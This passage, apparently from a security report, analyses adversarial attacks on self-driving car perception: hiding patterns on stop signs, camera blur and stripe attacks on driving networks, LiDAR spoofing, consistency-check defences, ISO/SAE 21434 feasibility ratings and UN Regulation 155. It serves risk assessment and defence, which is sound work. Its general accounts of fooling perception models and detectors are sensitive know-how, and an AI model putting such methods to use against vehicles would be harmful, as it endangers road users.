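The number of chances the car has to detect the sign is uncertain because it depends on how long the car needs to memorise one, which Wang and colleagues know only to be at most one second. They divide the distance over which the car can detect the sign by the distance it travels in that time. At 30 mph, with a detection distance of 30 metres, a car that needs a full second has about two chances, while one that needs a tenth of a second has about 22. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign at every chance about 80% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

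They re-examined the three hiding attacks on the research models the attacks were designed to fool, averaging over a range of such times. RP₂ hid the sign in 57% of frames on average, but they estimated that it would hide the sign for the whole approach only 6.6% of the time. The figures for SIB were 87% and 45%, and for FTE 48% and 5%. An appearing attack from the same paper as SIB did far better, with an estimated success rate of 88%.

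Real frames aren't independent, though. Two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same sign from almost the same angle, and the same model processes both, so a pattern that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, 20 chances would be no different from one, so hiding would succeed 90% of the time and appearing 10%. The true figures should lie between these and the independent ones. In the commercial tests, every combination either failed all three times or worked all three times, which suggests the outcome depended much more on the pattern and the car than on chance.

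The calculation also counts a late detection as a failed attack. RP₂ hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h that first detects a stop sign from 8 metres away can display it but can't stop in time.

Memory may not fully explain why the commercial cars resisted the attacks. The only model that no longer had a sign in memory 20 seconds after it disappeared still resisted all six combinations tried on it, possibly because the patterns did not transfer to its detector. The car on which two attacks succeeded kept signs in memory for at least a minute.

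Attackers may also do better if they design for the whole vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe SysAdv, a 2023 attack that accounts for how a car brakes and where its camera sits. It raised system-level success by about 70% over earlier hiding attacks, so some of those attacks may have failed because their designers optimised only for the detector.

### One network from sensors to steering

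An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path or a steering command. It may never produce a list of objects, so engineers have fewer places to check for errors. The attacker can also look for any change to the image that moves the steering, rather than making a detector miss a sign and hoping the planner reacts. The screen mounted on a car ahead worked this way, diverting two driving models to the wrong destination in simulation.

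*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated 1,130-metre route with heavy traffic. The attacks disturbed only the cameras. One blurred the images, as sound aimed at a camera stabiliser can. Another added coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and a third added faint patterns that a detector registers as extra objects.

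The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle. The table shows the results for blur and for the most severe stripes.

| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser: route completed | Transfuser: score | Interfuser: route completed | Interfuser: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 74% | 74 |
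| Blur in every frame | 65% | 0.1 | 9% | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 100% | 18 | 75% | 26 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 100% | 36 | 100% | 70 |
| Stripes in every frame | 0.3% | 0.3 | 100% | 60 |
| Stripes in every 4th frame | 100% | 100 | 100% | 13 |
| Stripes in every 11th frame | 100% | 22 | 100% | 100 |

Constant blur was disastrous for both networks, even though their other sensors worked normally. Even with fewer than two blurred frames a second, Transfuser scored only 36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles.

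The results for stripes are much less clear. Transfuser drove perfectly with stripes in every fourth frame but badly with them in every eleventh. Interfuser scored only 13 with stripes in every fourth frame but did better with them in every eleventh than with no attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a stripe happens to cover something important. The scores also appear to come from single runs, so ordinary variation in the simulated traffic could explain some of the differences.

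Different driving behaviour can also produce similarly low scores. When every frame had stripes, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 metres without committing a violation, so it was not a serious danger to other people. It scored almost the same under constant blur, but was a serious danger because it drove more than 700 metres and committed many violations.

Interfuser generally lost less of its score, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a separate safety controller that limits what the network can do. This suggests that end-to-end systems can still benefit from a conventional final check. However, the controller also made the car stop needlessly so often that it ran out of time even when nobody was attacking it.

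### Checking whether the data fits together

Most defences against these attacks look for contradictions. A car can compare its sensors with each other, compare each frame with the last, or check whether the readings are physically possible. For example, a phantom vehicle made of a few false points may not block the LiDAR's view of whatever is behind it, as a real vehicle would. If a parked car appears to jump 2 metres sideways between frames, at least one of those frames must be wrong.

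Consistency checks work well against crude attacks because most attackers can't control an error precisely or sustain it in every frame. They work less well against an attacker who keeps each change small, as the FusionRipper attacker tries to do. If an attacker alters all three sensors consistently, as in the earlier example, the checks have no inconsistency to detect.

Shen and colleagues found that only three of eight defence papers tested their defences against an attacker who knows how the defence works. The defences still worked in all three.

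Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², that compares the overlapping views of three cameras across two successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. But the researchers had trained it on the same three attacks they tested it against. Anomaly detection methods trained without any attack examples detected the blur but couldn't distinguish the stripes or the faint patterns from normal images. A new kind of attack might therefore get past AD² too. The researchers left attackers who know about the detector to future work.

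False alarms are an equally difficult problem. A check that runs 20 times a second runs 72,000 times an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would mean one about every 14 hours of driving. AD² raised none in 1,780 normal samples, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.17% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, and that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of these, but it would also give an attacker more time.

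### When the attacker wants the car to stop

A check is useful only if the car can do something safe when the check detects a problem. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car, but they didn't build one. An automatic stop is a serious obstacle to an attacker who wants a crash, but it also lets an attacker stop the car just by triggering the check.

This attacker needs very little precision, and simple jamming may be enough. They don't have to create a convincing pedestrian or shift the car's estimated position by a particular amount, and they don't mind if the car notices the interference. A more sensitive consistency check makes the attack even easier.

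Stopping is often harmless, but that depends on where the vehicle stops. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops at a junction can block an ambulance. Someone who wants to rob a passenger may only need the car to stop. Drones have fewer safe options, because even hovering in place depends on working sensors. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a study in which printed patches made drones detect objects that weren't there and freeze.

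Slowing down in proportion to the doubt helps this attacker less than an automatic stop does. If the car at the junction drops from 50 to 30 km/h when its sensors disagree, the distance it needs for a gentle stop falls from 32 metres to about 12. An attacker who wants to stop the car then only delays it, and one who wants to hide the stationary vehicle has to keep it hidden until the car is much closer, where its sensors can see the vehicle better.

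The car can also keep driving with the sensors that still agree, or pull over instead of stopping in its lane. A laser or loudspeaker has a short range, so a car that keeps moving slowly may soon leave the affected area. Moving doesn't help if the attacker is driving alongside, or if the car can no longer tell which sensors to trust. A remote operator can then take over, but Shen and colleagues point out that attackers can also target the link to the operator. An attacker who forces the car to stop and then hijacks the link could control the car without falsifying any more sensor readings.

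## Judging how likely an attack is

Carmakers can't test every vehicle against every attack that has worked in a laboratory, so they have to choose which attacks to take seriously. Many use ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. An analyst rates how much harm an attack would do and how feasible it is, then combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. Analysts use feasibility instead of probability because there are too few recorded attacks on driving sensors to calculate one.

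### Points for effort

The standard lets companies choose how to rate feasibility and suggests three methods, as Breier and Hou (2026) explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. In the most detailed method, *attack potential*, the analyst scores an attack on five factors and adds up the scores, and a higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
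| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, purpose-built 7, several purpose-built items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives the same points.

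### Three attackers at the junction

Suppose three attackers each want to make the car at the junction fail to stop. One alters the stop sign, one sets up a laser at the roadside, and one breaks into the car's computers over the mobile network. The table gives two ratings for each attacker, with one assumption changed between them. The ratings are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

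| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, with a pattern computed on a public model | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Sign, but the attacker must first extract the maker's model | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low |
| Laser, built by the attacker | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 34 | Very low |
| Laser, but someone sells a working device | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High |
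| Remote access through unknown flaws | 19 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 34 | Very low |
| Remote access, but the flaws are public and unpatched | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | High |

The sign attacker needs an expert's skills and up to a month, but only a printer and a public street. The laser attacker needs months to build equipment that can follow a moving car, and a clear view of the road. The remote attacker needs several specialists to find a chain of flaws that leads to the driving computer. This attacker can reach the car at any time, so the window of opportunity adds no points.

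In each case, changing one assumption moves the rating from one end of the scale to the other. If the harm is severe, the risk value rises from 2 for the home-made laser to 5 for the purchased one.

A single factor can change the feasibility rating, because the points for time jump from 4 to 17 once the work takes more than a month. If the laser attacker could build the device in four weeks instead of five, the total would fall from 34 to 21 and the feasibility would rise to low.

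Published ratings are just as sensitive. Breier and Hou's ratings of a single attack cover all four feasibility levels, depending on the attacker. The attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a vehicle computer's check of its own software. The first person to develop it scores 27, or very low feasibility. Someone repeating the published attack scores 11 on their own car, 15 in a workshop and 21 as a stranger with brief access to someone else's car.

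ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, compared two attackers who falsify a car's lane position on its internal network. One uses confidential design data and scores 21, or low feasibility. The other does about the same damage in simulation without that data and scores 8, or high. The difference in knowledge accounts for 7 of the 13 points, and the rest comes from needing less time and expertise. Both totals leave out most of the effort of getting onto the network, so neither describes a complete remote attack.

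### What the points leave out

The method has no separate factor for the chance that an attack will fail. The computed sign pattern is rated highly feasible, yet 28 of the 30 combinations in the tests on commercial cars had no effect. An analyst can allow for this only indirectly, for example by adding time for the attacker to find a pattern that works. The laser's 12 points apply only if hiding the stationary vehicle from the LiDAR is enough. If the attacker also has to defeat the camera and radar, the total should be much higher.

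The rating also doesn't account for detection. Ud din and Ahmed found that the standard's risk matrix gave the maximum value of 5 both to an attack that the car's monitors almost always caught and to one they almost always missed. None of the points reflect whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, either.

The standard's simplest method rates an attack's feasibility only by how the attacker reaches the target. An attack over a network is rated high, and one that requires physical access is rated very low. Sticking tape over a LiDAR is therefore rated very low, though it takes seconds, while a remote break-in that takes specialists most of a year is rated high.

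Other scoring systems can also reverse the order. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* uses DREAD, which averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Attacks on cameras score 4.8, attacks on LiDAR 4.6 and attacks on the brake controller 3.0. All three get the maximum 5 for damage. The brake controller scores lower mainly because it gets 1 for reproducibility and 1 for exploitability, while LiDAR gets 5 and 4. LiDAR's exploitability score might be lower if the analyst had to count the months needed to build a spoofer.

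These ratings are most useful for showing what an estimate depends on. A carmaker that rates the likelihood of a roadside laser attack as very low should record that the rating assumes nobody sells such a laser, and check from time to time whether that is still true.

### What the UN regulation requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN body that oversees international vehicle rules, makes risk assessment a legal requirement in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. Before a new type of vehicle can go on sale, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that considers every threat on the regulation's list and any other relevant risk. Otherwise, the authority must refuse approval.

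The list names sensor manipulation only in general terms. One entry covers false messages, such as GNSS messages. Another is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". A third covers physical tampering, including replacing a sensor or falsifying what it measures, for example by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), the participating countries revised the spoofing examples in a supplement that took effect in January 2024.

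The list doesn't mention cameras, LiDAR, altered road signs or patterns computed to fool a neural network. Aiming a laser at a LiDAR seems to count as interference with a sensor. It is less clear whether altering a sign is covered, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and altering a sign doesn't tamper with those. A manufacturer could argue that this is a matter for ordinary road safety, though an authority could reply that it is still a relevant risk.

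The listed defences don't fit sensor attacks well. The car must guard against false GNSS messages by verifying that messages are authentic, but this doesn't stop an attacker from relaying genuine ones. The manufacturer must guard against interference with sensors by applying security controls to systems with remote access, but these controls don't stop a laser. The most useful suggestion, comparing data from different sources, is listed as a defence against attempts to evade monitoring systems. If a listed defence isn't enough, the manufacturer has to find another.

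The authority also has to test a sample of the manufacturer's defences, concentrating on risks the manufacturer has rated high. A doubtful assumption about the laser attacker could therefore determine whether anyone tests the car against lasers.

### Simpler ways to do the same harm

Some researchers think attackers would rarely bother with a computed pattern. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Driverless cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind sometimes blows them down.

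Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised research on changes too small for people to notice. They found more than 50 papers on defences against such changes, but couldn't find a convincing example of a real product where an attacker would need the change to be invisible.

This argument can be tested with Breier and Hou's definition of dominance. One attack *dominates* another if it does at least as much harm and requires no more of the attacker on any of the five factors. Covering the sign with a bag scores only 1 point, for the window of opportunity, so it requires no more than the computed pattern on any factor. If the attacker only wants a car to run the stop sign, the bag also does as much harm, and so it dominates the pattern.

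The argument is weaker for other goals. A covered sign affects every driver and someone will soon uncover it, whereas a pattern that looks like graffiti might affect only certain cars for weeks. An attacker also has no equally simple way to hide the stationary vehicle beyond the line. Someone who wants a crash could still cause one with their own car, but they would be at the scene and might be hurt.

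For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm and near-harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from a computed pattern. They also examined some of the 9,000 phishing pages that a commercial detector could not classify confidently in a single month. Most of those they examined were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and others used tricks known for decades.

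That is good evidence about phishing, where attackers can try thousands of pages at almost no cost. Someone attacking a car faces different costs. The database search is also several years old now. Apruzzese and colleagues are themselves cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the human effort. This is a problem for judging attacks on vehicles, because without these figures it is hard to tell whether an attack is cheaper than a crude physical one using a bag or a brick.

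Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported the access that a white-box attacker needs to fool a finished model. When the researchers dropped the requirement for access to the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. They conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they usually do, although every type of attack they studied was possible in some systems.

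They also found that only 4.8% of participants allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries to a model, although many black-box attacks in an earlier review needed that many. Participants more often allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

The survey has limited relevance to cars. Only about 9% of participants' companies were carmakers or their suppliers, and the questions were about access that a company grants. Anyone can hold a picture in front of a Waymo car's cameras without the company's permission, though they won't see the model's output. Only 7.4% of participants described a similar arrangement, in which outsiders can submit inputs but can't see outputs. Attackers who can't see outputs depend on attacks transferring from a surrogate model.

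Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask when a defence is worth its cost. Models trained to resist computed attacks are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. If every error costs the same, the loss of accuracy is worthwhile only up to

z = p × A

where z is the loss, p is the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the company should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in a million is an attack, the acceptable loss is about 0.0001 points.

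An error caused by an attack can do more harm than an ordinary one, because an attacker can choose the moment when a missed object will cause a crash. The reasoning above treats all errors as equally harmful, and so implies that almost no carmaker should trade ordinary accuracy for resistance to attacks. In the same model, if an error caused by an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss of accuracy at one attack in a million rises to about 0.94 points. A carmaker can also use defences that don't reduce accuracy, such as cross-checking sensors or adding the stop line to the map.

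### What could make attacks cheaper

The argument that attackers choose the simplest method depends on current prices, and equipment is getting cheaper. Breier and Hou report that devices for disturbing a chip's power supply cost from tens of dollars, and devices that use electromagnetic pulses cost from a few hundred. An attacker can use such tools to extract software from a purchased car.

Identical software also spreads the cost of developing an attack over many targets. If an attack costs D to develop and m each time the attacker uses it, the cost per use is

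D/n + m

where n is the number of uses. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that development costs $200,000 and each use costs $50. A single attack then costs $200,050, but a thousand cost $250 each. Breier and Hou note that rules for certifying smart cards rate the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, while ISO/SAE 21434 combines them.

Different companies' models may also be based on the same original. Almost half of Grosse and colleagues' participants started with someone else's model and trained it further on their own data. An attacker who knows the original model can build a surrogate more easily.

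AI could further reduce the effort needed to develop an attack. Raff and colleagues mention the danger of automating the search for weaknesses, although they still advise most companies against paying for resistant models. AI can now do much of the programming needed to adapt a published attack to a new target. This would mainly reduce the time and expertise required, which account for 27 of the remote attacker's 34 points. None of these studies measures the size of this reduction.

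Lower development costs help remote attackers most, because remote attackers can repeat an attack across a fleet without travelling. An attacker with a laser still has to stand beside the road for every attempt. But someone who sells the device could spread the development cost over many buyers, as the makers of CAN-injection tools did by selling to car thieves.

### What people have done to deployed vehicles

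People have interfered with driverless cars for years, mostly by crude means. Police in Chandler, Arizona, had recorded at least 21 attacks on Waymo's test vans by the end of 2018. People threw rocks and slashed a tyre, and one man pointed a gun at a safety driver. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco smashed an empty Waymo's windows and set it on fire. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025.

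Other people have exploited the cars' caution, as the traffic-cone protesters did in 2023. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited. Others have exploited the way the service works. In 2025, about 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street as a prank. None of these tactics requires the cars' sensors to fail.

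Delivery robots have had similar trouble, with people kicking them, tipping them over and stealing the food. In Los Angeles, two men tried to steal a robot made by Serve Robotics, and the company gave its video to the police, who arrested them. An attacker who approaches a machine with cameras also risks being recorded and arrested.

People have deceived sensors too, but usually on their own vehicles. Early versions of Tesla's Autopilot checked whether the driver was holding the wheel by measuring small turning forces. Some owners attached a weight that produced a similar force, so they could take their hands off. In 2018, the US road safety regulator ordered the seller of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it for use in the United States. Some lorry drivers in Europe have long put magnets on gearbox sensors to hide how many hours they drive, which is probably why the UN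 regulation includes that example.

Both tricks are real sensor spoofing, and they are common because the owner benefits directly, has unlimited access and needs only a cheap object. A driver who isn't watching the road endangers everyone on it, but Breier and Hou warn that analysts often overlook owners because an attack on one's own vehicle seems to affect nobody else.

Public tests are harder to classify. In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober filmed a Tesla on Autopilot driving through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. He was demonstrating a weakness, not trying to hurt anyone, but millions of people learned about it. The wall didn't require a computed pattern.

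### What a lack of cases can show

None of these incidents involved a computed pattern or a laser aimed at a LiDAR. If such attacks were common and often caused crashes, we would probably know of some, because serious robotaxi crashes attract investigators and reporters. The lack of cases is therefore reasonable evidence that harmful attacks are not frequent.

It is much weaker evidence against rare or unsuccessful ones. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each attack has a 5% chance of being recognised and made public. The chance that none of k attacks becomes known is

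0.95ᵏ

Complete silence would be quite likely after 20 attacks (a 36% chance) but surprising after 60 (about 5%).

How likely investigators are to recognize an attack also depends on the method. A doctored sign stays in place until someone removes it, so investigators can find it after a crash. A laser leaves nothing behind, so investigators would depend on whatever data the car stored. A failed attack may leave no evidence of the attempt.

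Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to build in the ability to analyse attacks afterwards, but it doesn't specify which sensor data to keep or for how long. Manufacturers must report new attacks to the approval authority at least once a year, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish those reports. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the federal regulator, but these reports need not include an attack that causes only a needless stop.

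Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks, since disclosure can frighten customers and encourage imitators. They could publish the number of suspected attacks without explaining the methods. Even a complete record would describe only past attackers, and future attackers could make different choices if someone started selling a cheap attack device.

Pointing a laser at a cockpit takes no skill and brings no obvious reward, yet pilots in the United States reported more than 13,000 cases in 2023, because anyone can buy a laser pointer. A LiDAR spoofer is far harder to get and use. If spoofers became easy to get and use, the lack of a sensible motive might not prevent attacks.

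### The same person and a human driver

People can also attack human drivers, often with less effort. In 1996, three teenagers died in Florida when their car went through a junction where the stop sign was missing. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter for taking the sign, although an appeal court later overturned the convictions. Replacing human drivers with computers increases the danger only where an attack becomes easier, more harmful or harder to notice.

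| What the attacker does | Driverless car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or covers a stop sign | May not stop, unless its map includes the stop line | May not stop |
| Puts a computed pattern on the sign | May misread it | Sees a damaged sign and usually stops |
| Aims light at the vehicle | May miss an object or brake for a false one | May be dazzled |
| Stands in front of the vehicle | Usually waits | Usually stops, but may reverse or drive around |
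| Sends false satellite signals | May misjudge its position if other sensors don't correct it | May take a wrong turn, but can still see the lane |
| Breaks into the car's computers | May lose control of everything | May lose the engine or brakes in a connected car |

Removing the sign is at least as dangerous for a human driver as for a driverless car, and a driverless car with a good map may be safer. A computed pattern is a new danger because it can fool the car while looking harmless to people. A LiDAR spoofer is also a new danger because its light is invisible, so people nearby might not know why the car failed to brake.

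The biggest practical difference between robotaxis and human-driven cars so far may be that robotaxis are more predictable. A robotaxi will almost certainly stop and wait if someone steps in front of it, while a human driver might not. This makes harassing a robotaxi's passengers less risky for the attacker than harassing people in an ordinary car. But the robotaxi records everything and can call for help, which many human drivers can't do while dealing with a threat.

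Marchiori and colleagues compared human and automated drivers by how easy they are to attack, how quickly they respond and recover, and how well they adapt. They expect a highly automated car to recover from an attack faster than one that automates only a few tasks, because it can drive in more conditions without help. The researchers based these judgements on reasoning rather than on tests that put human drivers and automated cars through the same attacks.

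Human drivers vary, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, and each has to learn from their own mistakes. A company can correct a weakness in its whole autonomous fleet with one update, but until it does, an attack that works on one car will probably work on the others.
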